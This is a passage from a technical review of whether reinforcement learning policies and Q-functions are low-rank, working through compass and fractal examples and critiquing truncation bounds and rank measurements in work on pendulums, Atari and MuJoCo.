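In these tasks Q(1, 2) is ½ and Q(1, 1) is ¼, so any error in Q(2, 1) produces an error twice as large in Q(2, 2). The doubled error then enters the values of the preceding step, where it doubles again. To learn a good policy over H steps, the learner needs a number of samples that grows like 4^H. The setup is artificial, since the forbidden cell is the one with the best action, but the errors grow even though the low-rank structure is exact.

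### From low-rank values to high-rank actions

In the matching task with 100 states, a Q-matrix of rank three went with a full-rank policy. A smaller example makes it possible to follow the rank as the agent becomes more decisive. Suppose an agent has a target in one of eight compass directions and can move one unit in any of the same eight directions, after which the task ends. The reward is the progress made towards the target, so for target direction i and heading j

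Q(i, j) = cos(2π(i − j)/8)

Since cos(x − y) = cos x cos y + sin x sin y, this matrix has rank two, and its nonzero singular values are both 4. The greedy policy always heads for the target, so its table is the eight-by-eight identity matrix, whose singular values are all 1.

A softmax policy lies between these extremes. It takes heading j with probability proportional to exp(βQ(i, j)), where β, the inverse temperature, sets how sharply the agent prefers better actions:

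| Policy | Singular values of the probability table | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, β = 1 | 1, 0.45, 0.45, 0.11, 0.11, 0.02, 0.02, 0.004 | 0.45 |
| Softmax, β = 10 | 1, 0.97, 0.97, 0.90, 0.90, 0.84, 0.84, 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Greedy | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

Four modes account for 99% of the sum of squares at β = 1, but all eight are needed at β = 10. The agent whose probabilities are close to low-rank performs by far the worst of the three.

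The exponential creates the extra modes. It expands into a sum of powers, 1 + βQ + β²Q²/2 + …, with each power taken entry by entry. The entrywise square of a rank-two matrix can have rank three, the cube can have rank four, and so on. When β is small, the higher powers contribute little, so few modes matter. When β is large, they all contribute. Dividing each row by its sum afterwards leaves the exact rank unchanged.

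A few modes may be enough to recover an agent's best action even when its table of action probabilities has high rank. At β = 10, the three largest modes hold only 44% of the sum of squares, and some entries in the table rebuilt from them are negative, so they can't serve as probabilities. But an agent that picks the largest entry in each row still chooses the right heading every time. Imposing low rank on the logits, as Rozada and colleagues do, works even better, because two modes of the logits then reproduce the policy exactly at any temperature.

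### What the rank of a greedy policy counts

If a policy always takes a single action in each state, each row of its probability table contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. No two columns have a nonzero entry in the same row, so the columns are orthogonal. Each singular value is therefore the square root of the number of states in which the agent takes a particular action, and the rank is the number of different actions the agent ever takes.

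Truncating such a table to k modes preserves a share of the sum of squares equal to the share of states in which the agent takes one of its k most common actions. If an agent presses "right" in 95% of the states, its table therefore looks almost rank-one, even if the rule for when it presses something else is complex. If it uses all its buttons equally often, the table has no dominant mode, as in the matching task.

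The rank of the Q-matrix constrains this number surprisingly little. If Q has rank one, it has the form u(s)v(a). Ignoring ties, at most two actions can then be best: the one with the largest v where u is positive, and the one with the smallest v where u is negative. At rank two there is no such limit. In the compass example, there could be a thousand directions, and each would be the best heading for some target.

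The opposite mismatch is just as easy to produce. In an example with eight states and eight actions, action 1 is worth 3 in state 1 and 2 in every other state. Each of the other seven actions is worth 1 in the state with its own number and 0 elsewhere. The Q-matrix has full rank, but action 1 is always best, so the greedy policy matrix has ones in its first column and zeros elsewhere, which gives it rank one. Here, making the agent more decisive removes modes. Under a softmax policy, six of the eight singular values fall from about 0.11 at β = 1 to less than 0.0001 at β = 10.

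These cases are easy to misread because *Model-free Low-Rank Reinforcement Learning via Leveraged Entry-wise Matrix Estimation* (Stojanovic, Jedra and Proutiere, 2024) defines the "rank of a policy" as the rank of its Q-matrix. By that definition, the greedy compass agent, which uses all eight headings, has rank two, and the agent that always takes action 1 has rank eight. The definition suits the paper's purpose of estimating a Q-matrix from fewer samples. With S states and A actions, the number of samples its method needs grows with S + A instead of S × A. But a theorem about policies of low rank in this sense does not directly describe patterns of action.

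### Simple dynamics with complicated solutions

Rank also doesn't capture complexity within a single mode. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) describes a two-action environment whose state is a number s between 0 and 1. Action 0 doubles s and drops the whole-number part. Action 1 does the same and adds 2⁻ᴴ, where H = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. The reward is 1 if s is at least ½ and 0 otherwise, minus a small penalty for action 1.

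Doubling the state shifts every binary digit one place to the left, and the reward is the first digit. Adding 2⁻ᴴ flips digit H of the new state (carrying to the left if the digit was already 1). If H = 4, the state 0.10110 goes to 0.0110 under action 0 and to 0.0111 under action 1. The new 1 becomes the first digit three steps later and earns a reward. The best policy is therefore to take action 1 exactly when digit H + 1 of the current state is 0.

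As s runs from 0 to 1, that digit switches back and forth, and the policy has 2ᴴ⁺¹ separate pieces. It has 2,048 pieces when γ is 0.9 and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ when γ is 0.99, although the dynamics never have more than three pieces for either action. The optimal value function is a fractal. Dong and colleagues also prove that any piecewise linear policy that earns at least 92% of the optimal reward needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H. A network with a fixed number of layers would therefore need exponentially many neurons.

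Yet with only two actions, the row-centred Q-matrix has a single mode, and all of the complexity is in that mode's pattern over states. An analyst who found one dominant mode here would learn only that the agent chooses between two actions, and would still have to interpret a pattern with thousands of stripes.

The policy also looks very complex or very simple depending on how the analyst lays out the states in the table. In a table with one index per binary digit, the probability of action 1 depends on only one digit, so the table of these probabilities has PARAFAC rank 1.

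Later work reaches similar conclusions with circuits, which are networks of logic gates. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2023) constructs environments whose optimal Q-function cannot be computed by any circuit of fixed depth and moderate (polynomial) size. Computing the Q-function in these environments requires taking a majority vote over many binary inputs, which is known to be impossible for such circuits.

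Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, add policies to the comparison. They encode a hard logic puzzle in an environment with simple rules, so that computing either the best action or its value requires solving the puzzle. In another family of environments, the rules and the optimal policy are simple, but the optimal values are hard to compute. They therefore suggest that an environment's rules are generally the easiest to represent, followed by the optimal policy and then the optimal values.

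A policy can have much higher rank than the Q-values it comes from, even though picking the largest Q-value takes little extra computation. In the two-action environments of Dong and colleagues, the greedy policy has at most twice as many pieces as its Q-function. But the compass agent's policy has four times the rank of its Q-matrix, and adding more directions would make that ratio arbitrarily large. We therefore can't infer how many modes a policy needs from a theorem about circuits or pieces.

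### From worst cases to trained agents

The constructions rule out a general theorem that agents in simple environments have simple policies, whether "simple" means few pieces or few modes. They don't show how often complicated optimal policies occur.

Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 environments with random piecewise linear dynamics of at most four pieces and a horizon of ten steps. In 8.6% of them, the optimal policy had more than 100 pieces. When they chose dynamics that fluctuate more, 68.7% of the environments had optimal policies with more than 1,000 pieces. Complex optimal policies are therefore not limited to one carefully tuned example, though environments with a single state variable and random rules are hardly typical of robotics or games.

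Dong and colleagues also trained agents on one of these environments, where the optimal policy has 765 pieces and the optimal Q-function about 40,000. A Q-network with 16,384 hidden neurons failed to reach near-optimal reward even after a million trajectories, which they attribute to the network's limited capacity. A two-layer network of that width can represent only about 16,000 pieces. That is too few for the Q-function but more than enough for the policy, so the training method may also be partly responsible. Looking three steps ahead with a learned model of the dynamics brought the agent close to the optimum.

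They looked for the same problem in realistic tasks and didn't find it. They tried a simulated humanoid with varying goals, a robot hand that turns a cube, and a robot arm that reaches for, pushes and places objects. They also tried tasks with varying goals that are common tests of meta-reinforcement learning, which trains agents to adapt quickly to new tasks. With enough training data, ordinary networks matched the best known performance in all of these tasks, and adding lookahead didn't improve on this. This suggests that a large network can represent a good policy in such tasks, but it doesn't show that the policy is low-rank, because a network can also easily represent the compass agent's full-rank policy.

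These theorems describe the optimal policy, which can differ from the one a network learns. A two-layer network with one input and 1,000 hidden neurons can produce a function with at most 1,001 linear pieces, however many the task requires. In an environment like the one with binary digits, the trained policy would be far simpler than the optimal one and would earn less reward as a result. A researcher who finds simple structure in a trained policy should therefore check how well the agent performs before concluding that the task is simple.

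## Decomposing what trained policies output

Two research groups have written the outputs of trained policies as tables and checked how well a few modes reproduce them. Mazoure and colleagues did this for a car on a hill and a pendulum, and tried to prove limits on how much the procedure can reduce return. Rozada and colleagues did it for a pendulum alone. Both groups conclude that the policies are close to low-rank, and their results point that way. But the proofs assume much of what they are meant to establish, and neither group reports how few modes an agent needs to keep its return.

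### From a network to a list of coefficients

In any one state, a policy is a function of the action. Mazoure and colleagues expand this function in an orthonormal basis, a list of patterns ω₁, ω₂, … that each have length one and are at right angles to one another:

π = ξ₁ω₁ + ξ₂ω₂ + …, where ξₖ = ⟨π, ωₖ⟩

For a trained network, the procedure starts from the binned table described in the first section. Pruning then gives all actions the same probability in every state cell the agent never visited. The last step decomposes the pruned table and truncates it, keeping only the K largest coefficients.

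The theorems apply to one state at a time, but the algorithm decomposes the whole table, so its patterns cover states as well as actions.

Each bin holds an equal share of the agent's visits along its own coordinate, but combinations of bins can be crowded or empty. In the pendulum task, pruning removed between 94.5% and 98.5% of the table. Mazoure and colleagues attribute this to policies settling on a narrow path as training goes on, but the geometry of the observations probably explains more. In Gym, the library of test tasks they used, the pendulum agent observes the cosine and sine of its angle and its angular speed. The cosine and sine always lie on a circle. With 35 bins for each, that circle can pass through at most 136 of the 1,225 combinations, so at least 89% of the table's cells describe positions that no pendulum can take. The high share of pruned cells is therefore weak evidence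 that the policy is simple.

They also considered decomposing π(a|s) multiplied by the share of time the agent spends in s, which would give common states more weight in the truncation. They rejected this because recovering the policy would also require approximating the time spent in each state, and the errors from the two approximations would compound.

The Fourier version of the procedure needs care to repeat, because the text ranks coefficients by amplitude while the pseudocode in the appendix takes their real parts and keeps the largest. The pseudocode therefore drops large negative coefficients. Taking real parts also averages each entry of the table with its mirror image, which loses part of the policy. Mazoure and colleagues call the pseudocode heavily simplified, so their experiments may well have used the correct ranking.

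### What the truncation bound assumes

To bound the error from truncation, Mazoure and colleagues measure the distance between two policies in a given state by their coefficients:

distance² = Σ (ξₖ − ξ′ₖ)² / λₖ

The λₖ are positive weights that come with the chosen space of functions. They then assume that, beyond the Kth pattern, the two policies' coefficients differ by less than εᵏ√λₖ. Each remaining term is then below ε²ᵏ, and the terms form a geometric series whose sum is at most

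ε^(2K+2) / (1 − ε²)

as long as ε is below 1. If K is 10, this tail is at most 0.0000003 for ε = 0.5, but it can reach 0.52 for ε = 0.9 and 40 for ε = 0.99. Everything depends on ε, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a small one.

When the second policy is the truncated version of the first, the differences beyond K are the coefficients that truncation dropped. The assumption then requires the policy's own coefficients to shrink geometrically, which is a strong form of the low-rank claim. The lemma therefore quantifies the effect of truncating a policy that is already concentrated in a few modes, but it can't show that trained policies are concentrated.

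The convergence results cited in the appendix are weaker than geometric decay. For Fourier waves, the error generally shrinks in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of modes, and as a higher power of 1/K if the policy is periodic and smooth. Cutting the error to a tenth takes ten times as many modes at the 1/K rate, but only three or four additional modes under geometric decay with ε = 0.5.

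### From policy error to lost return

The next step is to turn an error in the policy into a loss of return. This uses the advantage A(s, a), which is the Q-value of an action minus the average Q-value under the policy in that state. For a truncated policy, Mazoure and colleagues arrive at

|change in return| ≤ average over states of M × Δ × Σₐ A(s, a)

where Δ is the tail from the previous step, M is a constant that converts it into a difference in probability, and the advantages are those of the truncated policy.

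The bound can't be right as printed, because negative advantages can cancel positive ones. The steering vehicle from the first section is a counterexample. Its policy gives the four actions probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, with the two good actions first. Keeping only the largest mode makes all four probabilities 0.25. Under that random policy, the two good actions have an advantage of +½ and the two bad ones −½. These add up to zero, so the bound allows no change in return, but the average reward falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

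The error is that the proof takes the absolute value of the difference in each action's probability but keeps the sign of the advantage. Taking absolute values of both fixes it. In the example, each probability is off by 0.15 and each advantage has size ½, so the sum over four actions is 0.3, which equals the reward lost per step.

The proof has two further slips. It uses the squared distance where it needs the distance, which makes small errors look smaller than they are (a distance of 0.1 becomes 0.01). It also drops a term proportional to the square of the tail, with a factor of 4|A|²γ/(1 − γ)², where |A| is the number of actions. For the pendulum experiment's 15 action bins and γ = 0.99, this factor is about 8.9 million, so the term is negligible only if the tail is tiny.

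The 2020 preprint by Mazoure and colleagues avoided the problem with signs by adding the largest possible advantage to the bound. But that term stays the same however many modes the truncated policy keeps, so the preprint's bound never approaches zero. A corrected version of the journal's bound would approach zero as the policy error does, but it would be much looser than the printed one and would still depend on geometric decay.

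The theorem also needs the truncated function to be a valid policy, which, as the first section explained, truncation doesn't guarantee.

### Bounds for binning and pruning

A separate bound on the binning error compares the policy's cumulative distribution with a step function that has one step per bin. In each cell, it multiplies the error along the states by the error along the actions, then sums the products over all cells. Multiplying is a strange choice, because the total would be zero if the state bins were exact, no matter how coarse the action bins were.

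To get from there to return, Mazoure and colleagues bound how far a change in the policy shifts the share of time that the agent spends in each state:

shift ≤ ‖Z‖ × (sum of singular values of the change in the policy table) × ‖T‖

Here ‖T‖ is the size of the table of transition probabilities, and ‖Z‖ is large when a disturbance takes a long time to die out in the environment. If the change comes from a truncated SVD, the middle factor is the sum of the dropped singular values. This is the paper's most useful theoretical result for the low-rank claim, because it shows what must hold besides the dropped modes being small. In an environment where small deviations persist and grow, dropping even a tiny mode can send the agent to different states.

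The bound is very loose in practice. The Mountain Car experiment uses 35 bins for each of two state coordinates and 10 for the action. If every action led to a single next cell, ‖T‖ would be √12,250, or about 111. The shift cannot exceed √2, so the bound is informative only if the dropped singular values add up to less than about 0.013. That is roughly a thousandth of the smallest sum of singular values that a probability table of this size can have.

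For pruning, they take over a result from earlier work on safe policy improvement. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the return changes by at most

(2r/(1 − γ)) × √((3|S||A| + 4 log(1/δ)) / 2N)

where r is the largest reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and N is the number of times they ran the agent. No change in return can exceed 2r/(1 − γ) if rewards lie between −r and r, so the bound is informative only when the square root is below 1. For Mountain Car that takes more than 18,000 runs. They used at most 200. The experiments suggest that pruning is harmless in these tasks, but the theorem gives no support for this at such sample sizes.

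### The claim that truncation steadies the agent

Mazoure and colleagues also argue that a truncated policy has less variable returns, which would be valuable in medicine or driving. Their lemma covers policies of the form π = σ(Q), where σ is a smooth positive function such as the softmax. It compares the variance of the Q-values over random starting states and actions, before and after truncation. It has three conditions:

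- The slope of σ at the truncated policy's average return is no larger than its slope at the original's.
- The part of the policy that truncation drops has an average that is small compared with its spread.
- A Taylor approximation (replacing σ by a straight line near the average return) is accurate.

The second condition is mild. If starting states and actions are spread evenly and truncation keeps the constant pattern, the dropped part averages exactly zero.

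The first condition is the wrong way round. Their derivation gives

variance before ≈ c × variance after + d

where c is the squared ratio of the slope after truncation to the slope before it, and d is positive or zero. To conclude that the variance before is at least as large as the variance after, c has to be at least 1, but the condition makes it at most 1. The lemma survives in the situation they describe as typical. If truncation lowers the return, and σ gets flatter as returns grow, c is indeed at least 1. They limit this case to positive rewards, however, and the pendulum's rewards are never positive.

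The experiments measure something slightly different, namely the spread of actual returns over 100 trials. These are the standard deviations after each step of the procedure, with half of all coefficients kept:

| Agent | Original | Binned | Pruned | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2,000 training steps | 114.5 | 110.2 | 107.8 | 84.8 |
| Pendulum, 3,000 steps | 333.1 | 317.7 | 301.5 | 191.8 |
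| Pendulum, 4,000 steps | 363.6 | 351.2 | 312.4 | 273.1 |
| Pendulum, 5,000 steps | 182.2 | 181.9 | 179.1 | 163.3 |
| Mountain Car | 28.1 | 29.2 | 26.1 | 11.0 |

The spread is smaller after truncation in every row. Truncation accounts for most of the fall except for the pendulum agent at 4,000 steps, where binning and pruning together lower the spread more than truncation does. For the pendulum agent with the most training, the total fall is only 10%. A standard deviation estimated from 100 trials has an error of about 7% if returns are roughly bell-shaped, so that fall could easily be chance, but the other four are too large for that.

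A smaller spread in Q-values doesn't necessarily mean a better policy. The steering vehicle that acts at random has the same expected reward in every state, so its Q-values vary less from state to state than those of most useful policies. Adding average returns to the table would make the spreads easier to interpret.

### What the experiments found

For the two control tasks, Mazoure and colleagues trained agents with soft actor-critic (SAC), a method that rewards an agent both for doing the task and for keeping its actions somewhat random. They then compared the returns of the original policy and of its reconstructions from Fourier waves, wavelets and the SVD, averaging over ten runs. The baseline was a policy built from K actions sampled in each state.

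In Mountain Car, all three decompositions matched the baseline's returns, with wavelets slightly ahead of Fourier waves. The gap to the original policy shrank steadily with more coefficients. This differs a little from the pattern expected under the low-rank claim, in which the gap falls steeply over the first few modes and then barely changes.

In the pendulum task, the researchers saved the policy at several points in training. After 5,000 steps, when it had become nearly deterministic, the three decompositions did about equally well. After 2,000 steps, when its actions were still very random, Fourier waves did better than the other two. They repeated the test on a second policy, a softmax over the Q-values that the same agent had learned. For both policies, the decompositions needed about a tenth as many parameters as the neural network.

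That last comparison is weaker than it sounds because the network has far more parameters than it needs to balance a pendulum. A table can have far fewer and still be full of detail. The SVD also can't have more modes than there are action bins, which is 15 for the pendulum and 10 for Mountain Car. The paper plots return against the number of parameters and doesn't identify a small number of modes that is enough.

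The use of SAC may also matter, because it rewards randomness and so keeps probabilities spread over many actions. In the compass example, tables with spread-out probabilities had fewer large modes than those of decisive agents. A policy trained without this reward could be harder to compress.

Their clearest example of truncation doing badly is the bandit turntable, a task in which the agent chooses a single angle and its reward depends on that angle. They drew the policies at random from mixtures of Gaussians of varying width instead of training them. They measured error by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. With Fourier waves, the error levelled off after about ten components, but it was large for policies that almost always chose the same angle. Fitting a mixture of Gaussians became unstable above 60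 components.

Narrow policies are hard to summarise with a few waves. The task has 100 angle bins. For a bell-shaped policy with a standard deviation of 0.5 radians (29 degrees), 9 of the 100 waves account for 99% of the squared size. With a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, reaching 99% takes 37 waves. If the agent always picks the same bin, it takes 99, because all the waves have coefficients of equal size.

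This seems to conflict with the pendulum result, where a nearly deterministic policy was no harder to reconstruct. The difference in grids may explain it. The pendulum has only 15 action bins, and a reconstruction that spreads probability over a neighbouring bin or two changes the torque slightly, which may hardly affect the return. The turntable has 100 bins, and every such shift counts toward the Wasserstein distance.

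Truncation can also improve a policy. In a constructed example, the rewards of many actions follow a smooth bell curve plus fixed measurement noise, and a policy that fits the rewards too closely also learns the noise. Keeping two Fourier components removes most of the noise, and the truncated policy earns more than the original. Sampling from the truncated policy does better than sampling from the original for any number of components up to ten. This works because the true rewards are smooth. In a task where the correct action changes abruptly between similar situations, the same truncation would remove detail the agent needs.

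### A pendulum controller as a tensor

Rozada and colleagues tested the claim on networks trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method that limits how much each update can change the policy. They trained one network on the pendulum task with continuous torques and another on the same task with three possible actions. They evaluated both on a grid with 100 values for each of the three state coordinates, which gave a 100 × 100 × 100 tensor of Gaussian means for the first network and a 100 × 100 × 100 × 3 tensor of logits for the second.

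They then fitted PARAFAC approximations of increasing rank. The relative error fell sharply over the first few terms, and was negligible at rank 5 for the means and similarly small at rank 20 for the logits. Tensors of these shapes have rank at most 10,000 for the means and 30,000 for the logits. They conclude that neural networks learn low-rank policies even when training does not require it, and they note that *Tensor and Matrix Low-Rank Value-Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* reports the same for learned value functions.

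This is the most direct evidence so far that a trained policy's outputs can be low-rank. A rank-5 approximation of the means takes 1,500 numbers instead of a million. The upper limits exaggerate the contrast, since hardly any tensor needs that many terms. But 5 is still far below the 3,356 terms that a tensor of a million random numbers needs at minimum, because each rank-one term has only 298 free numbers.

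Comparing the ranks with those of very simple controllers is more helpful. If the torque is a weighted sum of the three coordinates plus a constant, its tensor has rank at most 3. If each of the three logits is such a sum, the rank is at most 4. So the continuous policy needs slightly more terms than a linear rule, and the discrete one needs about five times as many. The discrete policy isn't necessarily more complicated, because it has a separate surface for each action, and three surfaces of rank 6 or 7 could account for a total of about 20.

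As in the earlier matrix version of this method, the ranks describe how the state coordinates combine, not how many patterns of action the agent has. When an agent controls one torque or chooses among three actions, the number of action patterns is small whatever the agent has learned.

The tensor's shape suggests that its three coordinates are the ones Gym provides. If so, the first two are again a cosine and a sine, and their possible values lie on a circle that touches only about 4% of the cells in a uniform 100 × 100 grid. The other 96% of the tensor contains the network's outputs for states that can't exist, so much of the low rank could come from smooth extrapolation to those states.

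The error measure makes this worse because it averages over the whole tensor. The overall error could be 1% even if the error in the cells that matter were 5% of the typical size of the means. For the discrete agent, the raw logits may also share a large offset that doesn't affect its actions but makes the relative error look small.

Rozada and colleagues didn't run the approximated policies in the environment, so we don't know whether the rank-5 controller can swing the pendulum up and keep it there. Most of the motion takes place far from the upright position, but balancing needs small, accurate corrections in a narrow range of states. They also didn't decompose an untrained network for comparison, so the low rank may not be a result of training. In the same paper, they train policies represented as low-rank tensors from the start, and these achieve good returns. This shows that good low-rank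 policies exist for such tasks, but not that ordinary networks find them.

A stricter experiment wouldn't be difficult. It would place the grid over the angle and the angular speed to exclude the impossible states, weight each cell by how often the agent visits it, and run the truncated controller at each rank.

### Larger agents

A limited search found no later study that decomposes the outputs of a larger trained agent, such as one that plays Atari games or controls a simulated humanoid. All the direct evidence therefore comes from tasks with two or three state coordinates and a single action.

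Work on larger networks more often decomposes their weights. *Optimal Policy Sparsification and Low Rank Decomposition for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, applies the SVD to the weight matrices of policy networks. A network can have low-rank weights without having a low-rank policy, and vice versa. A first layer of rank one passes on a single number, but in the matching task that number could be the state's index, which later layers could turn into a policy with 100 equal modes. A network with full-rank weights can choose the same action in every state if its biases keep the hidden units switched off.

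Binning is impractical when the state has many coordinates. With 35 bins per coordinate, a robot with 17 coordinates would need about 10²⁶ cells. Sampling states, as Yang and colleagues did for Q-values in Atari games, avoids this problem. A researcher could do the same for a policy by recording its logits in several thousand states that the agent visits, subtracting each row's mean and computing the SVD. The resulting action patterns would also be enough to run the truncated agent, since the policy's logits in any new state can be projected onto them before the agent chooses an action.

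## Rank measurements on value functions

Most of the evidence on larger agents comes from their Q-functions. Researchers have computed the rank of Q-matrices for Atari players, simulated robots and textbook control problems, and they usually report low ranks. Q-values that are high overall can by themselves make the measured rank low without affecting the agent's choices, yet researchers often cite these results as evidence that trained agents decide in a simple way.

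### Atari games

Yang and colleagues trained deep Q-networks (DQNs), which take in screen images and output a Q-value for each action, and computed the approximate rank of the Q-values in random batches of 32 states. In the first four games they show, the rank was usually about 3 or lower, although each game has 18 actions. Another four games with 18 actions varied more, with a rank of about 2 in Frostbite and Krull, 5 in Alien and 10 in Seaquest. They count 43 of 57 Atari games as low-rank but give no numerical cut-off. Some games also have so few actions that the rank had to be low.

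These ranks come from raw Q-values, with the level included. In the second section, a 32-by-18 table of random noise added to a common number had an approximate rank of 1. The rank depends on how large the common number is compared with the standard deviation of the noise, and smaller ratios reproduce the ranks of these games:

| Game | Reported approximate rank | Level-to-noise ratio that gives this rank without any structure |
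|---|---|---|
| Frostbite, Krull | about 2 | 9 |
| Alien | about 5 | 7 |
| Seaquest | about 10 | 4 |

These ranks would look the same if the trained agent's preferences were random, which they surely are not. Ratios of this size are also plausible because, if γ is 0.99, a Q-value adds up rewards over roughly the next 100 steps, and one wrong action often reduces that total only slightly.

The toy problem that motivated the study has the same weakness. It has 1,000 states, 100 actions, deterministic transitions and a random reward for each state–action pair, with γ = 0.95. Yang and colleagues solved it by value iteration, which repeatedly replaces each Q-value with the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The approximate rank fell quickly and ended low. They attribute this to how deterministic transitions link states to one another.

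The level explains this more simply. Suppose the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. With 100 actions, the agent can earn almost 1 at every step, so every state is worth about 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. Each Q-value is then about 19 plus its own random reward. The level accounts for more than 99.9% of the sum of the squared Q-values, so the approximate rank is 1, but subtracting the row means leaves almost pure noise with a rank close to the maximum of 99. Value iteration builds up the level within a few rounds, which would also explain why the rank fell so fast.

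### Matrix completion during training

If Q-functions are low-rank, pushing an agent towards low rank during training should help it learn. A DQN learns by moving each Q-value towards a target, the reward plus γ times the largest Q-value in the next state. Yang and colleagues changed how the agent computes that largest value. For the 32 next states in a batch, they kept a random 90% of the table of Q-values at first, and a larger share later. They filled in the rest with Soft-Impute, a completion algorithm that favours low rank.

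Scores rose in Frostbite and Krull, rose slightly in Alien and fell slightly in Seaquest. Across all 57 games, scores were slightly lower than with an ordinary DQN in only about four, and those games had a high rank. In Seaquest, the drop disappeared when the batch grew from 32 states to 128. Completion also helped double DQN, which corrects for overestimated values, and dueling DQN, which estimates the value of the state separately from the differences between actions.

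Completion helps more in low-rank games, which is the best evidence that the measured rank reflects a real property of the game. However, the target uses only the largest value in each row, which is an estimate of how good the next state is. Completion could therefore help by making that estimate steadier, even if the agent's preferences between actions have no low-rank structure.

The maximum of noisy estimates is also too high on average. With 18 equally good actions and independent errors of standard deviation 1, the excess is about 1.8. Replacing some entries with smoother ones should reduce this bias. That probably doesn't explain all of the gains, since double DQN already corrects much of the bias and still benefits. A useful control would be to fill the missing cells with the average of the known values in the same row. If scores improved as much, the gains would not depend on low-rank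 patterns of preference.

Yang and colleagues also used completion to solve the pendulum problem from the second section, updating only about 20% of the Q-matrix in each round of value iteration. They describe the resulting policies as almost the same as the optimal ones, but their figures for the pendulum's average deviation from upright show a growing relative gap:

| States × actions | Optimal policy | With completion |
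|---|---|---|
| 400 × 100 | 1.49° | 2.07° |
| 2,500 × 1,000 | 0.53° | 1.92° |
| 10,000 × 4,000 | 0.18° | 0.96° |

A deviation of one degree still counts as good balancing. But on the finest grid it is more than five times the optimal deviation, so completion loses much of the precision that a finer grid allows.

A theorem in *Tensor and Matrix Low-Rank Value-Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* shows how small losses can build up when an algorithm truncates the Q-matrix after every step of policy evaluation. Suppose each truncation changes no entry by more than B. An evaluation step shrinks the existing error by at least a factor of γ, and the truncation then adds at most B. The error therefore settles at or below

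B + γB + γ²B + … = B/(1 − γ)

which is 100B when γ is 0.99. This is a worst case, but it means that a truncation error much smaller than the gap between two actions can still end up reversing their order.

### Simulated robots

Sang and colleagues measured Q-functions in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents control robots through continuous torques. They trained agents on four robots for a million steps each, using SAC, described in the previous section, as well as DDPG and TD3, which learn a single best action for each state. For every combination of algorithm and robot, the average approximate rank of 64-by-64 Q-matrices fell during training.

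For DDPG, the rank ended at about two to three times the number of action dimensions. The two-legged Walker2d has six torques, so that is roughly 12 to 18 modes out of 64. These ranks aren't directly comparable with the Atari ranks, which come from squared singular values.

They suggest that the rank falls because networks generalise between similar states and learn from their own estimates, both of which smooth the values. A rise in the overall level of the values could also explain the fall, since it would lower the approximate rank even if the differences between actions stayed the same. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, DDPG ended with a return of about 8,000 over 1,000 steps, or 8 per step. With their γ of 0.99, that corresponds to Q-values near 800, whereas an untrained network's outputs are usually close to zero. If this rise explained the fall in rank, agents with higher returns should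 tend to have lower ranks, but Sang and colleagues saw no clear relation between the two when they compared algorithms.

The layout of the matrix may also lower the rank. If the 64 states and 64 actions come from the same 64 moments in the agent's experience, only 64 of the 4,096 cells hold a pair the agent tried. The others pair a state with an action the agent took in a different state, so the network has to extrapolate.

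Sang and colleagues also found that sampled matrices with higher rank tended to contain more uncertain Q-values. They measured uncertainty both by how much ten separately trained networks disagreed and by how rarely the agent had tried similar state–action pairs. They conclude that estimation errors raise the rank of a Q-matrix whose true structure is simple. But rarely visited states may also need unusual responses, which would raise the rank even if the Q-values were accurate.

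They then used Soft-Impute to replace the most uncertain 20% of entries during training. These are some of the average returns, each from three runs:

| Method | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DDPG | 1,192 | 7,967 | 715 | 1,348 |
| Replacing random target values | 1,863 | 9,819 | 340 | 1,721 |
| Replacing target values on which the networks disagree | 2,477 | 8,727 | 1,182 | 823 |

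The gains on Walker2d and HalfCheetah suggest that completion can help, but the results for the other two robots are mixed. On Ant, a four-legged robot, five of the six versions of completion tested did worse than ordinary DDPG.

The settings of Soft-Impute may be part of the problem. The algorithm subtracts a fixed amount from every singular value and drops the modes that would fall below zero. Sang and colleagues set this amount to 2% of the largest singular value. If the largest mode comes from the level, any other pattern with a typical size below 2% of the level disappears from the filled-in cells. At a level of 800, the cutoff is 16, or about two steps' worth of reward. The advantage of one torque over another for a single step could easily be smaller.

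### A full-rank matrix with one dominant mode

The most extreme figures come from Sam and colleagues. In their task, an agent searches for oil along a line of 400 positions for ten steps. At each step it chooses a position to move to and lands near it, with a random error that doesn't depend on where it started. It receives a reward of up to 1 for being close to the oil, whose location changes over time, and loses at most 0.04 for travelling.

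The optimal Q-matrix has full rank, 400, at every step. At the first step, the largest singular value makes up 99.5% of the sum of all singular values, and the stable rank lies between 1.000 and 1.004 over the ten steps.

The stable rank at the first step had to be close to 1, because those Q-values range only from about 8.3 to 9.6. Any table with entries in that range has a stable rank below 1.007, even if the entries are random. The largest singular value's 99.5% share of the sum of singular values is better evidence of structure, because that share would be only about 58% in a random table with entries spread evenly over the same range.

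The rules of the task show where this structure comes from. Since the next position depends only on the action, each Q-value has the form

Q(s, a) = f(s) + g(a) − c(s, a)

where f is the reward for the current position, g is the expected future value of the chosen destination, and c is the travel cost. The first term has no effect on the choice of action. At the first step it ranges from 0 to 1, so it accounts for most of the spread in the Q-values. The travel cost depends on the state and the action together and has full rank, but it is tiny.

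The sum f(s) + g(a) has rank two at most, and a high level brings it very close to rank one. If L is the average level and f̃ and g̃ are the deviations from it, then

(L + f̃)(L + g̃)/L = L + f̃ + g̃ + f̃g̃/L

The left-hand side is a rank-one table, and the last term is small when L is about 9. One mode can therefore contain both the level and the average preference between destinations. Since the mode's entries are all positive, the destinations have the same order in every state in this mode.

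One mode nearly describes how to act in this task, because the best destination hardly depends on where the agent is. An agent that ignores travel costs and always heads for the destination with the highest g loses at most 0.04 per step, or 0.4 in total, from a return of about 9. In a task where the agent has to respond to its situation, a single mode of this kind would fail, however large its share of the singular values.

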